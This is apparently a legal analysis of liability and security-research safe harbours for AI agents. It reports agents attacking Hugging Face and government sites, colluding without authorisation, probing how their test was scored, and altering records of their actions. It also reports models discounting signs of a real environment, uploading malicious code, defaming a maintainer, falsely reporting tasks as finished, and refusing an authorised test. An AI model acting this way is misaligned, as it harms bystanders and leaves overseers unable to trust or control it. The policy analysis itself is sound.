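The most serious of these cases began when OpenAI tested several models' hacking ability on a series of cybersecurity problems, a few of which may be impossible to solve. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) gives the dates from OpenAI's own investigation. The main attack on Hugging Face began on 8 July and peaked between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July. The next day OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a worried customer, whether any of its own data had been affected. An internal alert on 19 July led OpenAI to examine its own agents. It found the evidence on 20 July and publicly accepted responsibility on 21 July.

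Hugging Face published a technical account on 29 July, and OpenAI followed with 37 pages on 26 August. At OpenAI's request, the research organisations METR and Redwood Research examined the week of 7 to 13 July and published 91 pages. They identified about 1,200 agents that had been exchanging messages without authorisation, about 700 of which took part in the attack. The agents were mostly trying to find out how the test was scored so that they could make their answers look legitimate.

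OpenAI did not know about the attack until a week after it happened, which is nearly a complete defence to a charge that requires knowledge at the time. But OpenAI also conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", the kind of statement claimants quote in negligence suits. Proof would also be a problem, because the agents put a lot of effort into altering the records of their actions, which would be the main evidence at trial.

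On 10 September, Reuters' *Open AI's rogue agents used more sites than known* (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents had used more than ten previously undisclosed websites to communicate without permission. This did not amount to hacking, so the CFAA would be little help to the websites' owners even if they could prove intent. According to Nextgov coverage accompanying Graham (2026), *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, OpenAI's agents also accessed data from the Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission, and tried to hack the Education Department's website. A Taiwanese news report, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), says the recent targets that senators discussed also included the Australian government, several private companies and some university websites.

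Anthropic disclosed four incidents of its own between 30 July and 9 September. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) explains that the company had told its models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. In one case a model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic found that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. Its staff believed that the targets were imaginary, so they could hardly have intended to access real computers without permission. Johnson lists Meta and Google among the companies whose models have carried out similar hacks.

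The companies seem to have had little legal obligation to tell the public any of this. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, told Fortune (2026) that the transparency laws passed in the US so far would not cover these events. OpenAI has said it is developing a voluntary scheme for reporting such incidents.

The official response came mainly from Congress. Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation into the Hugging Face attack (Washington Examiner, *Josh Hawley opens investigation into OpenAI agents hacking Hugging Face*), and on 30 September he chaired a subcommittee hearing on attacks by AI agents. He invited OpenAI's chief executive, who declined (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*, 2026). Criminal charges were still hypothetical when Johnson surveyed the legal options two days after the hearing.

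### Whether anyone could be charged

Leonard Bailey once headed a cybersecurity unit at the Justice Department and helped develop its policy of not prosecuting good-faith security researchers. He told Johnson that he "would not be looking at a CFAA charge as the statute exists today". He also doubted that an amendment would necessarily help, because Congress is supposed to write such laws without reference to any particular technology. The obstacle that protects the artist also applies here, because as far as anyone has shown, no human at these companies asked an agent to attack an outside organisation. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, the security expert Marcus Hutchins likewise says that the offence lies in knowingly hacking a website.

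Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the senators to take the published reports on OpenAI and replace "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" throughout. The result, he said, would read like an indictment that contained the defendant's own confession. The substitution conveys how serious the conduct was, but it also adds the one element that is missing, a human mind. American courts can attribute an employee's knowledge of a break-in to the company if the employee was doing the job and meant to benefit the employer, but an agent has no human knowledge to attribute. Ohm seems to accept this, since he told the same hearing that the need to prove intent, a standard written for human perpetrators, could limit the use of hacking laws. His comparison is a better argument for changing the law than for concluding that OpenAI has broken it.

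Elimu Kajunju, a privacy and AI lawyer, thinks existing law may be enough. He argues that only the first company could claim not to have known that its agents might break in. After the second, third and fourth incidents, he says, every developer knows what the models can do, so the next break-in is "at a minimum knowing".

Kajunju's argument has some merit, but it does not prove intent. A haulage firm knows that some of its lorries will probably crash this year, but nobody thinks it intends the crashes. An operator who knows that agents sometimes break into systems is reckless, or at least careless, to run one without good containment. But the CFAA requires intentional access, and recklessness matters under it only once a prosecutor has proved that the access was intentional. The argument would be much stronger against an operator who watched a particular agent break into a website, changed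 nothing, and ran it again the next day. It also applies to small operators. After the summer of 2026, an artist who gives a capable agent an open-ended goal and a web browser cannot easily claim that nobody had heard of agents breaking into systems.

Legal responsibility may depend a good deal on what the operator told the agent to do. Forlini notes that OpenAI's report omits the exact instructions the company gave. If OpenAI's staff told the agents to use any means necessary, as Masnick believes, a prosecutor would have a stronger case, because the staff were testing these models for their ability to hack. Even so, permission to use any means inside a test falls short of an instruction to attack a stranger. The wording matters for the artist too, since "become well known in the city" will be easier to defend in court than "become well known, whatever it takes".

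### The Hawley–Murphy bill

On 1 October 2026, the day after the hearing, Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act in a press release that Targeted News Service carried. Reports differ on whether the senators had introduced the bill. Graham reported that day that they had, but a day later LaCasse, in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, wrote that they planned to. On 2 December, Rossini (2026) wrote in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* that essential gaps in liability remained, especially for the developers of models.

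The bill would amend the CFAA to make both operators and developers criminally and civilly liable for hacking by their agents. According to 葉, operators would be liable if they knew that the agent would recklessly cause hacking damage or loss. Roll Call, reporting Hawley's plans just before the announcement, described liability for reckless deployment. The difference could decide the artist's case. She did not know that her agent would break into anything, so she would not be liable under a test of knowledge. Recklessness usually means consciously ignoring a substantial risk, and a jury might well find that she did that when she did away with approvals for the sake of the show.

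Developers would be liable if they failed to put reasonable safeguards in place and knew, or should have known, that their agent could hack. In a test of hacking ability the second condition is always met, since a company would not run the test on a model that obviously could not hack. The case would therefore depend on whether the containment was reasonable. That standard is fair to OpenAI, which had the money to do better, but it would be harder on a university team of three who rent a model from a big company and build their own sealed environment around it.

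Neither 葉 nor Roll Call mentions any exemption for testing or research. Researchers also could not rely on the Justice Department's policy of not prosecuting good-faith security research, because the bill would also give powers to state attorneys general, whom federal policy does not bind. Murphy has said that executives should face punishment and possibly prison. He and Hawley clearly have large companies in mind, but 葉's summary of the operator's liability gives no minimum size, so the liability could extend to the artist, who is an operator.

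Ohm went further, suggesting to the subcommittee that Congress let consumers sue developers and deployers whenever an agent commits a cyberattack, and that it impose strict liability (liability without proof of fault) for deaths and serious injuries. Private parties can already sue under the CFAA, but only if they prove intentional access and $5,000 of loss. Hugging Face could presumably show that much loss, but the concert venue could not, because it only had to delete one event and change a password.

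### Laws that require no break-in

Bystanders who cannot use the hacking laws need another legal route. In his evidence to the Senate, Ohm expressed confidence in state tort law, which he called flexible enough to apply old principles to new situations. He also pointed to the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. The Commission generally has no power over non-profit bodies, so it is better suited to cases involving OpenAI than to those involving a gallery.

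Negligence is the most obvious claim. The injured person must show that the operator owed them a duty of care, breached it and caused them harm of a foreseeable kind, but need not prove intent. Kajunju's argument is strong here, because each published incident makes the next one easier to foresee. An operator who has read about the attack on Shambaugh will struggle to explain why nobody was reading the agent's posts. Negligence also reverses the perverse incentive in the criminal law, because failing to monitor the agent counts against the operator.

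In California, Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, bars a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The artist could not use that defence there, but the law does not make her liable either. She could still argue that the harm was unforeseeable, that something else caused it, or that another party shares the blame. Her lawyer would probably recast the autonomy argument as one about foreseeability, claiming that no reasonable person would have expected the agent to do what it did, and a jury would have to decide whether that was true.

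Many negligence claims fail because American courts generally do not award damages between strangers for purely financial harm, without injury or property damage. The owner of the wall has physical damage and a good chance of recovering the cleaning bill from the artist or from the courier who did the pasting. If the false calendar entry led the venue to turn away a paying band, the venue would have lost more money and might recover none of it. The six hundred people who received emails have even weaker claims. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), a former employee had sent messages to as many as 35,000 Intel staff on six occasions, and California's Supreme Court held that this was no trespass against the company's computers because the messages had not damaged or impaired them. By that standard, a single polite email from an art project is not a trespass either.

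Defamation is the natural claim for someone in Shambaugh's position. A claimant must show that a false statement of fact reached other people and damaged their reputation. An accusation of "gatekeeping" may count as opinion, which the law protects, so he would have to rely on the specific claims he disputes. He would also have to prove fault. A private individual usually needs to show only that the publisher was negligent, which is fairly easy when an operator gave an agent a blog, told it to push back against people and did not read what it wrote. A public figure must prove that the publisher knew the statement was false or seriously doubted it. The operator says they never read the post before it appeared, and if so, they neither knew it was false nor doubted it. Judges could differ on whether the volunteer maintainer of a popular charting library is a public figure in disputes about that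 library.

The operator's silence afterwards weakens this defence. They could have taken the post down at any time, and once they had read it and heard that Shambaugh disputed it, they were choosing to leave it up.

Fraud is harder to prove because it requires a person who knows a statement is false and intends it to deceive. When the Village's agents told charities that Heifer had endorsed their tool, no staff member knew, so no human committed fraud. Staff would have committed it if they had read the emails, seen donations arriving because of them and kept the money. Civil courts can also award damages for careless misstatements. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to compensate a passenger whom its website's chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares, and rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own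 actions. But Air Canada owed the passenger accurate information because he was a customer. It is much less clear that an experimenter owes the same to a charity that never asked to hear from the agent.

An agent with a wallet can also acquire things that are illegal for its operator to possess. If it shops on a darknet market, as the Random Darknet Shopper did, a parcel of drugs may arrive at the gallery. The operator did not choose the drugs and does not knowingly possess them while the parcel is sealed. Once she opens it and recognises the contents, she knowingly possesses them, and displaying them makes her legal position worse. An agent that collects files may likewise leave stolen passwords or medical records on the operator's server. Once she finds them, she has to decide whether to delete them, report them or keep them as evidence. Deleting them may look like destroying evidence of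 a crime, but keeping them may itself be an offence.

### Finding the operator

All these claims need a defendant. OpenAI and Anthropic identified themselves and are large enough to pay. But OpenAI, despite having a security team and complete records, did not know for several days that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. An individual who runs one agent from a rented server may never learn what it did, and the people it affected may never find out who ran it.

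The operator of the agent that attacked Shambaugh came forward only anonymously. Shambaugh could have sued an unnamed defendant and asked a judge to order GitHub to reveal who had registered the account. This works quite often, but it takes a lawyer and several months, and GitHub may have only a throwaway email address. The search would usually cost more than the damage from a defaced wall or a hijacked calendar.

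## Safe harbours for security research

Security researchers have probably won more legal protection than anyone else who experiments on other people's computers. The artist does not qualify for it, so a fairer test case is a researcher who tells an agent to find dental practices whose online booking systems expose patients' records. He lets the agent choose the practices, none of which has agreed to take part. He wants the flaws fixed and has no use for the records. If a security safe harbour can protect any public experiment with an agent, it should protect this one.

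### The American charging policy

The US Department of Justice's May 2022 policy, which is still current, lists eight factors for federal prosecutors to consider before they charge someone under the CFAA. Prosecutors weigh seven of these, such as how sensitive the computer was and how the crime affected the victim. The eighth is closer to an order to decline cases of good-faith security research.

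The dental researcher qualifies easily. He needs no licence, employer or particular nationality, and the policy does not list any forbidden techniques. He does not have to report what he finds, but he must use it mainly to improve security. Looking for flaws to extort money from the owners does not count as good faith.

The definition is less helpful to people who use strangers' computers to study agents. The findings must mainly protect the kind of device or online service that the researcher entered, or the people who use it. The dental researcher's findings would qualify because they concern booking systems. If a colleague ran the same agent on the same practices to see how far it would go when nobody stopped it, her findings would be about agents, so she would probably fall outside the policy however careful she was. The AI Village would have the same problem.

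The dental researcher must also work "in a manner designed to avoid any harm to individuals or the public". He can design such a method without knowing exactly what his agent will do, because "designed" refers to the precautions, and people often take precautions against things they cannot predict. Doctors who run a drug trial do not know which side effects will appear, so they limit the dose, watch the patients and agree in advance when to stop. The researcher can likewise cap the number of requests his agent sends, remove its access to email and give it read-only tools.

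The dental researcher will find it harder to judge how much testing is safe for a system he has never seen. Testers usually begin by scanning a network to find its machines and the services they offer. Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) warn in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* that a large scan can degrade critical services much as a deliberate overload attack would. A tester with one client can ask which machines are fragile. The dental researcher does not know which practices his agent will pick, so he needs limits that are safe for the weakest system it might reach. An agent that chooses its own targets can satisfy the policy, but perhaps only if it does very little to each of them.

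Suppose that, despite the researcher's precautions, the agent fills in a practice's contact form, poses as technical support and gets a receptionist to reveal her password. If this legally counts as the researcher's conduct, it no longer looks like research designed to avoid harm, although a sympathetic prosecutor might still consider the experiment as a whole. If it counts as something he neither did nor intended, he has little need of the policy, because a CFAA charge requires intentional access. The policy therefore helps him with what he intended to do, which was to send software into strangers' systems without their permission, but does little for him when the agent does something he didn't expect.

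Because a researcher cannot enforce the policy in court, he also depends on one prosecutor's reading of the facts. Prosecutors must consult the Justice Department's computer crime section before they bring a charge, and must inform the Deputy Attorney General if they mean to go against its recommendation. But a prosecutor may see the facts differently from even the best-intentioned researcher, as the law firm Crowell & Moring warns in *DOJ's Revised Prosecutorial Guidelines* (2022). Another of the eight factors makes this more likely with agents. Under it, prosecutors consider whether a case calls for more deterrence because it involves a new area of crime or a novel technique, and an agent that enters dental practices' computer systems might count as both.

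Crowell & Moring also describe how some programmers prove that a cryptocurrency system has a flaw by moving other people's money to themselves. A few have demanded a reward before giving it back. The firm could not tell whether the Department would accept this as good faith. An agent with a wallet could easily do the same overnight, and its operator would then have to return the money quickly or hope that the Department accepted what the agent did.

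The policy also handles warnings from owners awkwardly. When an owner clearly tells someone to stay out of a system they were previously allowed to use, the Department treats any later visit as unauthorised, provided the person received and understood the message. If a dentist sends the warning to an address that only the agent reads, the researcher has not understood it. Like the knowledge requirement in the CFAA itself, this rewards operators for not paying attention. A researcher acting in good faith should at least give the practices an address that a human reads.

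Whatever the Department decides, a practice that loses a day's bookings can still sue, and a state prosecutor can still bring charges under state law.

### Portugal's Article 8-A

Until April 2026, a researcher in Portugal who entered a system without permission could be committing a crime, whatever the motive. ECIJA's *Ethical Hackers and Cybercrime* traces this to Article 6 of the country's 2009 cybercrime law. Decree-Law 125/2025 added Article 8-A, which excuses unauthorised access and the interception of data in some circumstances. This protection is much more secure than the American policy's, but it has many more conditions. The easiest way to judge them is to imagine the dental researcher working in Lisbon.

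The researcher's sole purpose must be to find vulnerabilities, and he must not have created them. According to ThaiCERT's *Portugal amends cybercrime law, allowing security researchers to legally test systems* (2025), he may earn his normal professional pay but no further financial gain. A salaried researcher meets this condition, and an agent instructed to earn its own running costs plainly would not. It is less clear whether a freelancer who lives on rewards for reported flaws does.

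A researcher's actions must be proportionate and go no further than the purpose requires. To prove that a booking system exposes patients' records, a person might open one record, ideally their own, but an agent might download three thousand to be thorough. The researcher can limit the agent to one record per medical practice, but he has to enforce that limit in the software that connects the agent to the internet, because an instruction in the prompt may not be enough.

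The ban on harm is stricter than its American counterpart because it covers results as well as methods. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the research must not have any adverse effect on the people and organisations concerned. A researcher whose cautious scan crashes an old server could therefore lose protection through bad luck. This is fair to the server's owner, but it makes the safe harbour least dependable when the operator cannot predict what the agent will do.

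An operator can enforce much of the list of forbidden techniques by limiting what an agent can do. An agent that cannot send messages cannot phish, and one that cannot upload files will find it hard to install malware. To prevent messages, the operator would have to block contact forms and chat windows as well as email. The operator would also need legal advice about passwords, because the law forbids stealing credentials and it is not obvious whether trying "admin" on a login page counts.

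The rules on data create an extra problem for a researcher who uses an agent. If the agent runs on a rented model, it sends whatever it reads to the developer's servers, where the model uses it to plan the next step. An exposed dental record may therefore reach another company, possibly in another country, before the researcher has seen it. A prosecutor could call this unnecessary copying or a breach of data protection law. The researcher can avoid the problem by running an open-weight model on his own computer, though that model may be weaker.

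An agent could meet the duty of immediate reporting better than a person, since it can write the report within seconds of finding a flaw. But the researcher may tell only the owner and the authorities about the flaw, which rules out the live display that makes an experiment public in the ordinary sense. If the AI Village's agents looked for security flaws, its public logs would show each one they found to anyone watching, and the artist's gallery screen would create the same problem.

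The ten-day deadline for deleting data starts when the owner repairs the flaw, but the owner may take months to do so or never reply. In the meantime, the researcher is holding personal data, such as someone's dental history. An agent may also have left copies in its memory file, its logs and the developer's records. The researcher can delete his own copies, but the logs are also the best evidence of what the agent did. The sensible course is to remove the personal data from the logs and keep the rest, although this takes more work than deleting everything.

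Even if someone meets every condition, the law protects them only from punishment, and only in Portugal. A practice in Porto may keep its bookings on a server in Ireland, and an agent choosing from search results may not notice that the server is abroad. VdA's *Cybersecurity law* (2025) summarises an interview in which the Portuguese lawyer Inês Antas de Barros warned, before the law took effect, that applying it carelessly could undermine its aim of making organisations more resilient. Woolslayer welcomes the law and wants clear guidance to go with it. For agents, guidance on copying and passwords would be the most useful.

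### The British plan

The UK government has chosen a much narrower defence. In February 2026, the technology minister Kanishka Narayan told a parliamentary committee that the Home Office was developing a "limited defence" to section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990, which makes unauthorised access a crime. In the same debate, two opposition parties proposed formal reviews of the Act (TheyWorkForYou, *New Clause 18*, 2026). The Liberal Democrats withdrew their proposal after Narayan said the only question was how to reform the Act. The government then announced in the King's Speech that the reform would be part of a National Security Bill (Computer Weekly, *Computer Misuse Act reform to move forward in National Security Bill*).

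The change was still only a plan in July. Poireault (2026), in *Police Chiefs Cite TfL Hack in Push for Cybercrime Risk Orders*, reported that two heads of policing agencies were still making the case for cybercrime risk orders, which would restrict what cyber criminals can do. The government wants to create these orders in the same bill.

A week after the King's Speech, people briefed by officials described the defence to The Record (*UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one*). They said it would cover only scanning internet-facing systems. Researchers would have to carry out the test personally and stop as soon as they identified a vulnerability. Only British nationals accredited by the UK Cyber Security Council could use the defence. About 300 people have that accreditation, or 0.4% of the nearly 70,000 who work in the sector.

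The dental researcher fails at once unless he is one of the 300. Even if he is, he cannot confirm that a booking system exposes patients' records without looking at one, and the rule requires him to stop before then. Owners routinely ask for proof before they act on a report, and people in the industry told The Record that a report without it is nearly worthless. Patients might see this differently, since a researcher who stops early has not read their dental records. The rule protects their privacy for now but leaves the flaw open to the next visitor, who may misuse the records.

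The plan does not expressly exclude AI agents. The Record found that officials had not addressed whether a test by an AI system could count as one conducted personally by an accredited person. The requirement to conduct tests personally cannot exclude all software, because nobody scans thousands of machines by hand. Parliament would have to distinguish a program that checks addresses its user entered from an agent that chooses where to look. If British judges regarded an agent as a mere tool, as the Ninth Circuit did in Amazon's case against Perplexity, its tests might count as conducted personally. But The Record also reports that researchers could not direct others to act for them, and that this would interfere with how senior professionals oversee automated tools. An operator would take a considerable risk by relying on the defence before a court had settled the point.

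The limit to section 1 also matters because the Act contains a separate offence of impairing a computer, which a person can commit recklessly. If the agent's scan brought down a practice's booking system, a defence to unauthorised access would not cover a charge of impairment.

The government has reason to be cautious. In January 2025, the science minister Patrick Vallance rejected an earlier amendment because criminals could use it as a loophole, according to Computer Weekly. Agents make this worry more serious because a scan by a researcher's agent looks the same to the dentist as a scan by a thief's, and either operator can write "security research" in the instructions. *Accepted Practices for Good-Faith Security Research*, a guide for researchers, acknowledges that police and system owners have trouble telling the two apart even when people do the work. But Portugal deals with this by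 relying on conduct that a court can check afterwards, such as whether the researcher reported the flaw and how much data he took. Accreditation is a poor substitute because it identifies people who have passed an assessment but gives a court no evidence of what their agents did. Jen Ellis, who advises the government on cyber policy, objected that it would "criminalise the individual, not the act".

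Companies that want to use agents are asking for the opposite. Sabeen Malik of the security company Rapid7 told Computer Weekly that defenders need to run automated scans and agentic red-teaming (attacks by AI agents to test a system) at machine speed, because attackers already do. She wants a legal defence based on the public interest. Her argument is a good one for letting companies use agents to test their own systems and their clients', which they can already do with consent. It is weaker for systems whose owners have not agreed to a test, such as a dentist's, because an agent that finds flaws faster can also crash more systems before anyone notices.

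### A promise from the owner

The oldest way to avoid a hacking charge is to ask the owner for permission. Many organisations now give permission to everybody at once by publishing a vulnerability disclosure policy, which sets out the systems outsiders may test, the methods they may use, and how they must report what they find. Such a policy often includes a promise not to sue, which usually covers anyone who follows the rules. Of these protections, only this one removes a private claim, but it doesn't stop third parties from suing. If a hospital publishes such a policy, for example, a patient whose record leaks during a test can still sue, and so can the company that hosts the hospital's booking system.

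An agent that picks its own targets could check for such a promise before testing a site. Many websites have a standard file called security.txt, which gives a contact for reporting flaws and often links to the policy. The dental researcher could limit his agent to sites that link to such a policy. The agent would still choose its own targets, but only among owners who had agreed in advance, so the experiment would be much easier to defend than the original.

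Relying on disclosure policies poses three difficulties. Few dental practices are likely to have one, so an experimenter would mostly be testing larger organisations that already take security seriously. Many policies forbid automated scanning, and an agent could miss this if it doesn't read the terms closely. Agents can also be misled by what they read online. Somebody could publish a generous promise that appears to cover a rival's website but doesn't bind the rival.

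### The agents that stayed in bounds

An owner's consent can allow researchers to test AI agents on live systems. In 2025, Lin and colleagues at Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and the company Gray Swan AI compared agents with ten security professionals on the live computer science networks of a large research university. The networks had about 8,000 machines in 12 sections, seven of them open to the public internet. Each professional received $2,000 and had up to ten hours to work. The researchers tested six existing agent systems and two versions of their own, ARTEMIS, in which a supervising model creates and directs other agents. They ran ARTEMIS for 16 hours and scored the first ten.

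The better version of ARTEMIS came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten humans. It submitted 11 flaws, of which nine (82%) were valid. It also exploited an old server that the human testers had given up on because their browsers would not load the page. It cost $59 an hour and the cheaper version cost $18, excluding the wages of the people watching them. Only 55% of the cheaper version's submissions were valid.

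A member of the research team watched each agent's actions in real time throughout the session and could end it, while a member of the university's IT staff monitored the network. They could stop an agent in three independent ways, by killing its process, shutting down the machine it ran on or cutting off its network connection. The researchers listed the sections of the network the agents could enter. Everything else was off limits, including outside suppliers and cloud providers. Phishing and anything likely to cause an outage or lock people out of their accounts were also forbidden. The university's disclosure policy provided a safe harbour and prohibited destructive testing.

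No agent went out of bounds or did anything the team classed as unsafe. This is encouraging, but it rests on a few runs with 2025 models, and some of the agents barely got started. Claude Code and another system refused the task, and a third stalled while still exploring the network. In the summer of 2026, much more capable agents broke out of an environment that OpenAI had built to contain them. The university's staff also knew about the test and manually approved suspicious actions that its defences would normally have blocked, which a dental practice would have nobody to do.

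Even this test involved bystanders, since students and staff relied on the network and had not individually agreed to the test. But the university could authorise access on their behalf and was responsible for its own systems. Its IT staff were on hand, and the researchers made sure every flaw was fixed before they published. The dental researcher cannot offer his targets comparable safeguards, because he does not know who they are until his agent has chosen them.

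The study also weakens the case for using unwilling targets. Lin and colleagues wanted realistic conditions because laboratory tests leave out much of the noise and interaction of a working network. They got most of these conditions with a consenting owner. The main thing they missed was how defenders react when they do not know that a test is under way. An owner can arrange that too, by telling its managers but not its security staff.

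### Whether an agent will stop

Britain's plan depends on the researcher stopping when he finds a flaw, and Portugal's proportionality rule requires something similar once he has enough proof. ARTEMIS tended to submit a finding at once and move on, which would help it meet these conditions, whereas the best human testers used a flaw to get further into the network. On one remote-control system, ARTEMIS reported some minor faults but missed a serious one, found by 80% of the human testers, that let an outsider run commands on Windows machines.

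But this was a weakness in the agent's hacking, and a better agent presumably wouldn't have it. The study did not test whether agents obey an order to stop. Its scoring rewarded testers for going further, with full credit for exploiting a flaw and less for only verifying it.

ARTEMIS's design would also make such an order hard to apply. When it found something worth investigating, it launched another agent in the background, and at its peak it ran eight in parallel. If one of them finds a flaw in a dentist's login page, the other seven may be halfway through testing the same practice. A rule that the researcher must cease activity as soon as he identifies a vulnerability could require all eight to halt, or only the one that found it.

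An agent may also report a flaw that doesn't exist. ARTEMIS reported that it had logged in with default passwords because the server returned "200 OK", the standard code for a successful request. The login had failed, and the server was sending it back to the login page. A person looking at the screen would have seen this immediately. Eight of the ten professionals submitted no invalid findings, so a rule that forbids confirming findings would harm agents' reports more than people's. If the dental researcher's agent sent a thousand reports with the better ARTEMIS version's error rate, about 180 practices would receive a false alarm, and some would pay a contractor to investigate it.

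An operator should therefore not rely on the agent to stop itself or to report truthfully that it has stopped, since Shapira and colleagues found agents reporting tasks as finished when they were not. Separate software can do better by freezing every agent working on a practice as soon as one of them drafts a report, then waiting for a human to decide whether to look further. This would make the experiment slower and less autonomous, which most dentists would probably prefer. It would fail when an agent has found a flaw without recognising it, as would any rule that depends on recognition.

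### What the shields have changed

The CyberUp Campaign, which lobbies for reform of the Computer Misuse Act, found in 2020 that 80% of security professionals worried about being prosecuted for doing their jobs. The campaign has an interest in this result, which measures worry rather than abandoned research. British industry bodies told The Record that some firms send sensitive work through countries with clearer laws. That is better evidence of changed behaviour, although the firms also have an interest in saying so.

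Individual cases support reform less clearly than campaigners suggest. Police visited Simon Whittaker, a security consultant in Belfast, after somebody wrongly connected his research with the 2017 WannaCry attack. He told Computer Weekly that reform would let him look at things in more detail without worrying. But a statutory defence operates in court, so the police could still have visited him. A clear instruction to investigators might do more to prevent such visits than a change in the offence.

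Researchers nevertheless have good reasons to want a statute. One researcher, whose company works with the police, admitted to a senior officer that he had entered a criminal's network during an investigation. The officer told him not to worry, because prosecutors would consider the public interest. Researchers pointed out to The Record that a company cannot get insurance or instruct its staff based on such an assurance. The American policy is a more formal assurance of the same kind.

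It is difficult to show that the American policy has reduced prosecutions. When the Department of Justice announced it, the Deputy Attorney General said that the Department had "never been interested" in prosecuting good-faith research. If that is true, there were few such cases to prevent, and a low number since 2022 is weak evidence that the policy worked. Its main effect would be on researchers who would otherwise have avoided such research, and they do not appear in court records. Counts of reported flaws would not measure this effect either, because AI tools now find many flaws regardless of the law. Portugal's law has been in force for only eight months.

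There is a little more evidence on the opposite fear, that safe harbours protect criminals. The Record reports the industry's view that Germany, France, the Netherlands, Belgium and the United States all have less restrictive rules than Britain, and that none has reported difficulty prosecuting cyber criminals as a result. This counts against Vallance's concern about a loophole, but those countries relaxed their rules with human researchers in mind. With an agent, one person could carry out ten thousand intrusions in a week and claim good faith for all of them, and prosecutors have little experience of checking such a claim.

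Disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) examined ten American state bills on advanced AI and found no safe harbour for AI-assisted security research in any of them. The bills place duties on developers, not researchers. Michigan's, for example, would require large developers to plan for "a cyberattack conducted by or assisted by a foundation model". A developer with that duty has a reason to make its models refuse security work and to suspend customers who persist. Claude Code refused the university test even though the owner had agreed to it, so the developer may stop the dental researcher long before a prosecutor considers his case.

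## Safe harbours for testing AI models

A researcher who rents a model from an AI company to see how far an agent will go when nobody stops it has more to fear from the company than from a prosecutor. The company's terms of service probably forbid much of what she plans, and if it closes her account, her experiment ends, even if the Department of Justice approves of her motives. Since 2024, AI researchers have been asking developers to promise not to sue people like her or close their accounts.

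### What changes when the test concerns behaviour

A security tester looks for a way past a barrier, whereas someone who tests a model's behaviour mostly sends it requests. These testers might try to get around the model's safety training with a prompt, which is called a jailbreak, or repeat a request in a language the model handles less well. They have valid accounts and the developer's own software answers them, so hacking laws are an awkward fit. The developer's terms of service apply much more clearly, because they usually ban attempts to obtain forbidden output and make no exception for people who mean well.

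It is also harder to agree on what counts as a flaw in an AI model. The owner of a login page that admits strangers will want to fix it, but if a model gives a racist answer once in fifty attempts, its developer might reply that the question was a trick. Harley Geiger and Tanvi Chopra, writing for the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, point out that much AI testing is meant to find problems such as inaccuracy, discrimination or faked intimate images. Protections written for "security" research may not cover this work.

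If a tester persuades a chatbot to write something libellous, nobody else sees it unless she publishes it, but an agent with a blog can publish it without her, as one did about Scott Shambaugh. Behaviour tests therefore avoid harming other people only if the model has no tools that can reach them. The people who drafted the existing safe-harbour promises mostly had chatbots in mind.

### The 2024 proposal

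The idea of a safe harbour for this kind of testing comes largely from *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024), the full version of the proposal that the Knight First Amendment Institute published. The paper widens the Justice Department's definition of good-faith security research to cover any unwanted behaviour that a company's usage policy normally disallows.

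"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" reports that researchers lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. In its most detailed case, an artist found that Midjourney's image generator had a "visual plagiarism problem", and the company repeatedly suspended the artist's account without warning or explanation. The suspensions came without refunds and soon cost hundreds of dollars, and blanket bans on credit cards and email addresses made it hard to open a new account. Midjourney's terms at the time warned customers that if they knowingly infringed copyright and this cost the company money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You". OpenAI tried to get the *New York Times*'s copyright suit dismissed by alleging that the newspaper's research into its model was hacking.

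Much of the remaining evidence comes from informal conversations among people who do this work, and Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that these left out anyone who had already given up. They also observe that testers who fear suspension choose tamer subjects, and may examine a model's text instead of its use of tools. If so, this fear has discouraged research on the abilities that let an agent harm strangers.

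Under the proposed legal safe harbour, a company would not sue a good-faith tester for bypassing its technical protections, and would treat the research as authorised under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). It would waive any terms of use that forbade the test. If someone else sued the tester, the company would make it known that the research was done in good faith. The promise would cover only civil claims, so a tester who got a model to produce illegal images could still face prosecution.

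The technical safe harbour would protect testers' accounts. The company would make reasonable efforts not to penalise good-faith testers, and could not use possible embarrassment as a reason to restrict research. It would also run an appeals process and restore accounts it had wrongly suspended.

To do this, the company must distinguish a researcher from someone who merely claims to be one, since both may send the same alarming requests. Longpre and colleagues suggest that testers register in advance. A tester would give her name, institution, account, timetable and the forbidden topics she plans to explore. If the company's software flagged her account, staff could compare her activity with her registration. Alternatively, a university or non-profit could vouch for its researchers and take responsibility for any misuse of the access it gave them.

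In return, the tester must stay within the systems the company has opened to testing, report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. She must not invade privacy, disrupt systems or destroy data. If she comes across personal data, she must stop, report it and delete her copies. Her compliance is judged afterwards, and the company should not be the only judge.

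Someone who tests a chatbot for an afternoon can easily meet these duties. The dental researcher's colleague will struggle to, because her agent may leave the permitted systems on its first day. She can register her research topics but not the people the agent will write to.

Longpre and colleagues also compared the policies of seven developers and found that none gave full protection. OpenAI came closest. After reading a draft of the paper, it extended its safe harbour to academic research on model safety, though the limits remained unclear. Anthropic and Meta protected only security research and reserved the right to decide alone whether a tester had acted in good faith. Cohere permitted stress tests if testers reported the harmful output, but did not promise not to sue. Google, Inflection and Midjourney had no legal safe harbour for testing models. Only OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney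 had an appeals process for suspensions.

### Developers' policies in 2026

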